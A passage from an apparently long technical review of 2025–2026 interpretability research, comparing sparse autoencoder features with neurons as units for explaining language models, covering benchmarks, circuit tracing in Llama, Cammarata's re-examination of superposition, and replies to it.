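Two large comparisons in 2025 tested whether features make practical tasks easier, as one might expect if they were the model's own units. Both found that they did not, according to Peng and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. The features gave no advantage, even when there were few training examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels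 were wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B in a benchmark called AxBench. Four simple methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder. They also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. The model had to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into a fluent and relevant answer. Prompting the model to do this and fine-tuning it both worked better than increasing the matching feature. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

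Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can only lose information from the original activations, so a classifier with access to the originals has an advantage. The classification results give no sign that features compensate by presenting the information more conveniently, even with little training data, where this was most likely to help. The steering result is more disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply to Wu and colleagues whose title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

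These comparisons are only indirect evidence about how models work. A linear classifier can succeed by finding information that the model never uses, so its direction may not be part of the model's computation. Prompting steers models well because companies train them to follow instructions.

### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng and colleagues argue that the comparisons tested the wrong use. In each one, researchers chose a concept in advance and tried to detect or produce it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it produces a long list of candidate concepts without being given one.

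One of Peng and colleagues' examples is hypothesis generation. Movva and colleagues trained autoencoders on collections of text and looked for features that predict outcomes such as which headlines attract readers or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. The features from headlines included one for protest and dissent, and those from speeches included one for criticism of inaction by Congress. A linear classifier cannot produce such a list, because someone first has to choose the concept and label examples of it. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, so a familiar idea like surprise can count if the researcher did not know that it predicts clicks.

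The argument explains why autoencoders can be useful despite the poor results on classification and steering. For research on headlines, a feature only has to describe the text, whether or not the language model uses it. A dictionary with arbitrary divisions may still suggest a good hypothesis, which researchers can then test on new data.

Peng and colleagues' other main example does concern the model. Researchers at Anthropic have used features to find out what a model represents while it adds numbers or after it writes the first line of a poem. Such findings depend on the features being involved in the computation, and a feature's label can't establish that. This use of features can also fail. In Anthropic's audit of an altered Claude Haiku 3.5, no feature represented the idea behind the model's odd habits.

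### Testing what a feature does

The most direct way to address the random controls is to change a feature and see what happens to the output. Bricken and colleagues ablated single features, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation vector, and recorded how the loss changed on each token. Removing the feature for DNA sequences made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. They also fixed a feature at a high value while the model wrote text, and the text matched the feature's interpretation.

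The autoencoder's training ignores how features affect the model's output, so if those effects match the text that activates a feature, the match must come from the model. Ablating a feature is a better test of ordinary behaviour than fixing it at an unusually high value, because ablation removes a contribution that the model was actually making. A high value shows what the feature's direction can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

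Passing a causal test does not always show that a feature represents a fact. In the editing test on Gemma, the choice of which features to exchange is learned, so many features together can change a fact even if none of them represents it. Ablating one feature and comparing the result with a specific prediction makes this kind of false positive less likely.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make such predictions from the weights alone, without reading any text that activates the feature. For feature i and token t, they calculate two numbers:

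input score = **e**ᵢ · **w**ₜ

output score = **d**ᵢ · **u**ₜ

Here **e**ᵢ is the feature's input vector and **d**ᵢ is its direction, rescaled as the model would before its final step. The model uses **w**ₜ to represent the token as input and **u**ₜ to calculate how likely the token is to come next. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature promotes the token. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

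Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling, similar in the model's representation, and score clearly higher than the others. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of two Gemma models met all three criteria on output scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none met them in the early layers and more than half did in the last. On input scores the pattern reversed, so early features in Llama mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly predict them.

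These shares depend on where the researchers set the limits. They set each limit at the median of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The changes from layer to layer are more informative, and those for output scores stayed much the same when the researchers moved the limits.

To check the predictions, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each one with a non-semantic feature that was active on the same token and had a direction of similar length. They measured the change in the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, for the token the feature was predicted to promote. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for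 semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. Because the test used each feature's strongest example, the usual effect is probably smaller.

Many features that promote no recognisable group of words still affect the model's attention. An attention layer determines which earlier tokens to take information from by comparing a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each candidate. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would change the queries and keys in the next layer. Some features concentrated a token's attention on a few others, and some made a token attract attention from many positions. Switching off features of the first kind typically affected attention at least 43 times as much as switching off matched features without this role. For the second kind, the effect was at least nine times as large.

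In the Gemma models, most of the features with the strongest influence on attention failed the semantic test. An explainer would still write a phrase for each one, based on the text that activates it. The phrase could be accurate but leave out the feature's main effect, which is to change where the next layer gets its information.

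## January to October 2026: circuits traced through neurons, and the early evidence re-examined

Much of the case against using neurons as units of interpretation came from InceptionV1, GPT-2 and a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Neurons in most current language models work differently. In 2026, one team traced circuits through these newer neurons, and Nick Cammarata re-examined the vision examples that had started the argument.

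### Neurons with two poles

Llama and Qwen have the newer kind of neuron, with a gate vector **g** and an up vector **u** instead of a single key. For the stream vector **x**, its activation is

a = SiLU(**x** · **g**) × (**x** · **u**)

SiLU(z) is z · sigmoid(z), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Researchers call the whole design SwiGLU. The table shows the results for readings of 3 and 2.

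| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron's activation can be large only when the gate reading is positive, and it then takes the sign of the up reading, positive or negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector, so the two signs have opposite effects on later layers. Cammarata calls each sign a pole of the neuron.

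The poles can respond to different text. One neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages, such as the German "werden". Both poles relate to plurals in this case, but the formula does not require them to be related. Other neurons effectively use only one pole. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron whose gate is open only when its activation is negative.

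OpenAI's 2023 prompt replaced negative activations with zero. This did little harm in GPT-2, whose neuron activations never go far below zero, but in Llama it would hide the negative pole completely. Pooling positive and negative activations is no better, because a neuron with one clear meaning on each side would then look like a mixture of two.

### Neurons as the parts of a circuit

In January 2026, researchers at Transluce and Stanford asked whether the neurons of such a model could serve as the parts of a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of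 four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means every unit is fixed at its average. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. The team also ran the reverse test, which fixes the circuit's units at their averages and leaves everything else running. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model's preference for the right verb should disappear.

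The "neurons" that earlier circuit studies used as a baseline were coordinates of the MLP layer's output, not actual neurons, and the studies found that circuits needed far more of them than features. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, whose contributions add up to a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each neuron changes nearly all of these numbers, so a circuit may need thousands of output coordinates to include one neuron's effect. When Arora and colleagues used neuron activations instead of output coordinates, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

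The switch left neurons somewhat behind features. The team closed the remaining gap by changing how they chose which neurons to include.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, because switching off each of Llama's 458,752 neurons in turn would take too long. A gradient measures how much the verb preference changes per unit of change in an activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its estimated effect is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The neurons with the largest estimated effects form the circuit.

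The gradient changes along the way from 1 to 3. The usual method, integrated gradients, therefore averages it over several points, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats some parts of the computation as constants for each sentence: the attention weights, the sigmoid inside SiLU, and the number that rescales the stream before each layer. The rest of the computation consists of sums and products, and one backward pass through the model gives the credit for every neuron.

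RelP halves the credit that passes through each side of the product inside a SwiGLU neuron, because the activation would otherwise be counted twice. With the sigmoid frozen at a value s, the activation is s times the gate reading times the up reading. If these are 0.95, 3 and 2, the activation is 5.7. Doubling either reading alone would double the activation, so without the halving each reading would get credit for all 5.7, for a total of 11.4. This doubling would repeat at every MLP layer on a path, making the total 32 times too large after five layers.

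RelP only selects the neurons. The team tested the resulting circuits on the original model, with nothing frozen. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, counting a neuron once for each token on which the circuit uses it. Circuits made of features were no smaller, even though they could also include the autoencoder's error, which has no equivalent for neurons. This error is the part of a vector that the autoencoder's features fail to rebuild, and nobody can interpret it.

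In two Gemma 2 models, circuits built from activations were again much smaller than those built from outputs, and nearly as small as those built from features. But they needed many connections between neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the best method used about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness on the task of choosing between "is" and "are".

### Reading a circuit about Texas

A small circuit is useful for interpretation only if people can understand its parts. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, using the descriptions that Transluce had generated in 2024. The explainer had described some neurons poorly even though their meaning was fairly simple. Its description of one neuron's positive pole began "words indicating qualities or categories", but the researchers found plural nouns in several languages in the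 pole's strongest examples, including "EVs" and a Russian word for "deep blue". The description of another pole mentioned "direct references to objects or concepts", but the researchers found that it responds to plural subjects such as "they".

They then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had studied the same task in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and found that the model it studied first gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

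In Llama, 257 neurons each received at least 0.5% of the total credit. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same six groups in a different model. To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

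Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by rescaling a single neuron, whose description was 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had found no such effect from any single neuron in GPT-2, but they had chosen neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations scored, while Arora and colleagues chose this one by its estimated effect on the answer.

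The Texas circuit shows that some important neurons are readable. It gives much less evidence about whether the other 234 are, because the researchers left those out, partly because their descriptions were less helpful. They had also excluded 12 neurons by hand before tracing began. They think a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The cat, the car and the dogs

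In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that neurons were never badly mixed in the way the field believed. The essay is partly a retraction, since Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit used to introduce superposition in *Zoom In*.

In that circuit, InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector out of wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car signal seems to spread over a set of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as storing the car feature in spare capacity, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because storing a feature this way is worthwhile only if it is later recovered, as the read-out in the pentagon network recovers five features from two neurons.

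The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that AI agents reinterpreted the "dog" neurons after tracing gradients through the circuit and switching off connections. The agents concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. Feature visualization had shown only dogs because the training images contain far more dogs than cars, so the procedure tended to drift towards dogs as it adjusted an image. The signal for a front-facing object later splits and feeds both the car and the dog classifications.

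DeepTech (2026), in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？*, reports that Cammarata also re-examined neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, and found that they share a shape, a sharp V that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while soft, round shapes suppress it. The original researchers had looked for a shared property and seen only whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts. In the new account, the whiskers came from the visualization method, which adds details of common training images if they raise the activation even slightly. To limit this, Cammarata's team kept the generated images close to the way real images activate the neuron, and looked at what inhibits it as well as what excites it.

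The flames are good evidence because nobody would predict them from "cats and cars". But after seeing two kinds of picture, it is easy to find something they have in common. A stricter test would test the neuron on many V shapes that are neither animals nor vehicles and count how many activate it.

The car circuit, at least, no longer looks like clear evidence for superposition, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. The nearest candidate in language models is probably Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons, whose activations add up to a nearly perfect detector. However, the researchers added the activations themselves, so the result does not establish that a later neuron does the same.

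### Messy layers and a bottleneck

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which made superposition look like the normal state of deep layers. Cammarata blames the architecture. InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and has no residual stream, so any information a later layer uses has to pass through all the layers before it.

To test this, Cammarata trained a more modern design, ConvNeXt, on the same images and at about the same size. DeepTech lists residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, among its differences from the older design. In the modern network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser categories. For example, they used one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions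 divided them among several.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep layers are messy because the world has more features than a network has neurons. The two networks were trained on the same images and had similar numbers of parameters, yet only one had messy deep layers. But their designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixing, these 10 should have been unreadable. According to 高, each one was clear but broader than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced various more specific ones.

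The result fits Cammarata's account, but it may also fit the superposition hypothesis. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features shared neurons only if they were rare. Curves and edges appear in almost every photograph, so under the hypothesis an early vision layer is one of the least likely places to find arbitrary mixing. Applying the same squeeze to a layer that handles rare things, such as names or idioms in a language model, would be a harder test.

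### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many neurons still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

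Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find a fragment of spelling and a phrase about home repairs, and could reasonably call it polysemantic. Cammarata's point is about how these meanings came to share a neuron. Superposition combines features because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. If neurons grow by small steps, the other meanings should be close to the known ones, and a researcher can look for them there.

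Saved copies of a model from different points in its training make this testable, and Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1. But there is no standard for how short a step must be. 高 illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli. Four or five steps of that size can connect almost anything. A fair test would give the same agents random collections of inputs and measure how often they found an equally convincing path.

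Cammarata's account predicts that neurons in a model with limited capacity will respond to broad categories. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, with only 512 neurons, was such a model. One of its neurons responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which fits the prediction well. Another responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which seems hard to explain under this account unless the neuron developed during training along a path that nobody has traced.

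### What the 90% counts

For a current language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits:

| What the pole responds to | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results. In 2023 OpenAI counted 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as explained under its most generous measure, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted a neuron as explained if a short description predicted its activations with a correlation of about 0.7, whereas the new figure is based on a judgement about how many functions a pole has.

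The new estimate also counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, and a neuron can have both. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of two-pole neurons. Even those neurons may do one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative. Counting poles separately makes sense because they have opposite effects on the residual stream, and their signs let later layers respond to them differently. It is still an easier standard than the one neurons did not meet in 2023.

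How many jobs a neuron has also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which a strict judge would count as two jobs and a lenient judge as one. The tools also make related jobs look unrelated. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, when often the neuron was responding to "boat" being about to come next.

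The choice of which activations to study probably matters most. If a neuron is rarely strongly active, the top half of its range contains only those rare cases, while the top half of its active tokens contains mostly weak activations. Cammarata prefers to go by the neuron's range. In small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

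However, strong activations cannot distinguish the two theories, because both predict that they will look clean, as they did even for some mixed neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. The theories differ on weak activations, which should be unrelated to the neuron's main meaning under superposition and close to it under Cammarata's account. The essay's examples support Cammarata's account. A Trump neuron's weak activations include MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron's include other voyages and steam engines. Counting how often weak activations are close to the main meaning in a random sample of neurons would provide much stronger evidence than examples.

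DeepTech reports one test on a random sample of 200 neurons. Agents used each neuron's explanation to write new texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. Among the explanations that could be tested this way, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. In some experiments, an agent that had seen only the explanation wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of over ten billion tokens.

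These explanations are far better than those of 2023. In Huang and colleagues' test, even GPT-2's best-explained neurons were active on only 64% of matching phrases, and any activation above zero counted as a success. But the new test cannot detect whether a neuron responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to five and the explanation describes one of them exactly, every matching text will activate the neuron and no near miss will. Finding the other four requires starting from the text that activates the neuron and checking how much of it the explanation covers.

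### Replies in November

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected on different grounds. The post asks how many neurons a model needs at once. For each of 23 open models, the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest number that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%, a figure they took from Goodfire's own work.

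| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about 20-fold.

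These figures do not contradict the 90% estimate, since each of the 286,000 active neurons could have a single job. But having so many active neurons limits how useful single-job neurons are for explaining a prediction. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining only the choice between two forms of a verb, and they left all the other neurons at their average values. Explaining a whole prediction would involve a thousand times as many, and nobody can read that many descriptions for one token.

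inneratom-ai also raises a doubt about mixture-of-experts models. These divide an MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In two such models, an expert's neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent there. When the researchers grouped the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This does not affect the estimates for Qwen3-32B, which has no router. The post promises a separate study of the 90% claim.

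In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is short of capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. It yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

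The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so even if every neuron has one clear meaning, those meanings have to overlap in the stream. In that case, dictionaries trained on the residual stream, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, could be separating a real mixture, while those trained on MLP neurons would be dividing what was already separate.

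## November 2026: neurons judged by their effects

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although its activations make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron. Shone and Dunlap use this example to argue that researchers should judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them.

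Transluce's 2024 description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. An explainer that looks for what the activating passages have in common can easily miss the name, because the passages share only the word the model is about to write.

The example separates two properties that are both called "polysemantic". A neuron has mixed inputs if unrelated kinds of text activate it, and mixed effects if it adds unrelated concepts to the residual stream. Its inputs can vary without limit, but it always adds the same vector, with only the size and sign changing. It isn't strange for a neuron to have mixed inputs and a single effect, since a computer program can also take the same action under many different conditions.

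If a network stores features in superposition, changing one neuron should have mixed effects. In the pentagon network, raising neuron 1 by 1 raises the read-outs for three unrelated features, A, B and E, by 1.00, 0.31 and 0.31, and lowers those for C and D. Neuron 2 distinguishes A, B and E from one another. Looking for mixed effects is therefore a more direct test of superposition than collecting the passages that activate a neuron, which most researchers had done since 2020.

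Still, a neuron with a single effect isn't easy to use for every purpose. The John neuron helps explain why the model wrote "John", but someone monitoring the model for talk of hacking would learn little from it, since a high activation could equally come from text about Bible study. The tool and the evangelist share little besides a name, so the neuron has a single meaning only if we count the word itself as the meaning.

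### Reading what a neuron adds

To find out what a neuron's output vector means, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. The lens turns a vector in the residual stream into a ranked list of words:

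1. The researchers run the model on a prompt and calculate how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ would change the stream at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. They average the Jacobians over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is a single matrix for the layer, J.
3. They multiply the vector **h** by J and pass the result through the model's own last step, which rescales it and uses a fixed matrix U to give every token in the vocabulary a score.

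In symbols,

lens(**h**) = softmax(U · norm(J**h**))

For a neuron, the output vector **v** takes the place of **h**.

Averaging over contexts separates a vector's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose that adding a vector raises the score of "John" by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in three contexts, and changes the score of "rabbit" by 1.5, −0.7 and −0.6. The first context alone would suggest that the vector means "rabbit". But on average, the vector raises "John" by 0.7 and "rabbit" by only 0.07.

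An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the model's last step directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It gives meaningless words in many earlier layers where the J-lens gives sensible ones.

Reversing a vector reverses its ranking of words, so a neuron has opposite readings depending on the sign of its activation. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds −**v**, and its top words are those at the bottom of the list for **v**.

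*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. Most of what a model represents lies outside the part of the stream that the lens describes well. A neuron could add "John" and also something that has no one-token name, and the list would show only "John". Neurons that mainly redirect attention, as many of Liu and Deng's features did, may produce no recognisable words.

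### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap used the lens to revisit three old arguments against studying neurons, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The first argument is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. At that rate, a 257-neuron circuit like the one Llama used to get from Dallas to Austin would have two or three mixed contributions, which a researcher could handle. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the view that neurons normally mix concepts. The result is less conclusive than it looks, though, because the lens has blind spots and can miss a second concept.

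Other researchers at Anthropic were still describing neurons in the old way that summer. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron activation contributes to several features, which vary with the context. They assumed this and did not set out to test it. But a list of words for a fixed vector leaves out the role of context, since later layers may use the same vector differently in different texts.

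Turner and colleagues study how two components in a crowded residual stream can have a strong connection in the weights without ever being active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher who inferred a neuron's role from its weights alone could therefore credit it with effects it never has. The J-lens reduces this risk by averaging over real prompts, and switching the neuron off on a real prompt reduces it further.

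The second argument against neurons is that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. If "John" were one direction in layer 10 and a different one in layer 20, we would need a separate dictionary of meanings for each layer. But Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. We should expect some stability, since a vector written in layer 10 is still part of the stream in layer 20. Moving a neuron's output to another layer is a good test, because the vector should have a similar effect there if the layers share a code. The J-lens's correction for changes between layers can still be useful, because a code can drift enough to spoil a reading that ignores the drift even when the concept stays recognisable.

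The third argument concerns facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so many researchers concluded that no single neuron is worth reading. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that each fact is spread across many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.3 logits to the right answer's lead over the runner-up, and the rest of the model favours the runner-up by 6 logits. The right answer then leads by 6 logits. Switching off one neuron cuts the lead to 5.7, and the answer changes only when more than 20 are off. Each neuron could still have a clear and relevant meaning, and so could those in Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where changing a single neuron did not change GPT-2's answers.

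Spreading facts over several neurons may also help explain how a model could store more facts than it has neurons if its MLP neurons are not in superposition, a question Linsefors raises. If each fact uses five neurons out of 100, there are about 75 million possible sets of five. A model could use only a small fraction of these sets, because facts that shared too many neurons would interfere with each other. But the number of facts need not be limited to the number of neurons, even when each neuron has one meaning.

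The importance of the result on facts depends on what counts as related. Many neurons active on a prompt about Paris will have something to do with France, whether or not they help the model recall the fact.

### Removing the weak activations

Two weeks earlier, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had published a more systematic study as the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They also gave a neuron's function priority over the similarity of the texts that activate it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

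Tigges and colleagues first asked how many of a layer's neurons matter on a given token. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them in each layer, according to inneratom-ai. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

If the loss was 2.00 before, it would now be about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small change for the removal of so much activity. Removing it all at once is better evidence than switching off weak neurons one at a time, because thousands of tiny contributions could have added up to something large, but here they mostly didn't.

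Whether the damage is "modest", as Tigges and colleagues call it, depends on how it is measured. If doubling a model's training compute lowers its loss by about 3%, then a 2.9% rise in loss cancels the gain from roughly one doubling. Gao and colleagues had used this kind of conversion from loss to compute to judge their GPT-4 autoencoder, and it makes small changes in loss look much larger.

The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, which every token passes through and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included, which implies around 830 out of 4,600 per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed only 12%, or about 550, to stay within the same rise in loss, so it is still less sparse than the 92.2% suggests.

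Some weak activations also matter. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where the gate and up readings are both negative. The gate function SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so these activations are small unless the up reading is very large in magnitude, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will discard most of them. If reasoning depends on them, average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to which abilities the model has lost.

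The rest of the study concentrates on each neuron's strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence. By definition, a neuron is in this range 6% of the time, so on an average token about 250 of the 4,096 expert neurons would be. This is close to the 320 that the model needed, which makes the restriction easier to defend than the one in earlier work, where researchers looked at a neuron's top 20 examples and hoped they were typical.

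It is still a restriction, because a description that holds for the top and bottom 3% of activations can be wrong about the other 94%, and the weak activations are where superposition and Cammarata's account differ. Removing these activations shows that the model mostly works without them, but not what they were responding to.

### Sorting a neuron's firings by role

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different functions a neuron has. For a strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. This part of the computation is the activation's subcircuit. They clustered similar subcircuits into what they call modes, so the activations in each mode have similar causes and effects.

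This avoids a problem with PRISM and *NeuronScope*, which can split one function of a neuron into several because the passages are on different topics. A subcircuit comes from the network under study, so two passages on different topics belong together if the same neurons are at work in both.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. When a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough for the researchers to identify and describe. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

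One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. It is not obvious whether to count this neuron as having one meaning or two, because Colorado accounts for most of its influence and someone explaining an ordinary prediction could ignore the tornadoes. The two meanings may also be related, since "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending and Colorado does get tornadoes.

The result also depends on how heavily the clustering weights a neuron's causes relative to its effects. The John neuron presumably gets its input from neurons for software in one case and from neurons for scripture in the other. A method that gave weight to those causes could find two modes, while Shone and Dunlap, who asked only whether the neuron adds unrelated concepts, would find one effect. "Most neurons have one dominant role" and "neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts" are different findings,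 because a neuron can satisfy either without the other.

A low number of clusters might reflect the clustering method more than the neurons, so Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline. A random direction combines many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so nobody expects it to have a function of its own. If random directions also had one dominant mode, the finding would not be specific to neurons.

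Comparing neurons with arbitrary directions is a useful control but a weak test. If superposition were true and each neuron took part in five features, a direction that mixed 500 such neurons would take part in many more, and the neurons would look clean by comparison. The test can show that neurons are a better choice than arbitrary directions, but showing that they are the best choice would require comparing them with directions trained to be clean.

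### Predicting activations from a description

In the last part of the study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways, including detection, which Paulo and colleagues had used for features in 2024. When the alternative was random text, the judge model was right 95% of the time about whether a neuron would fire.

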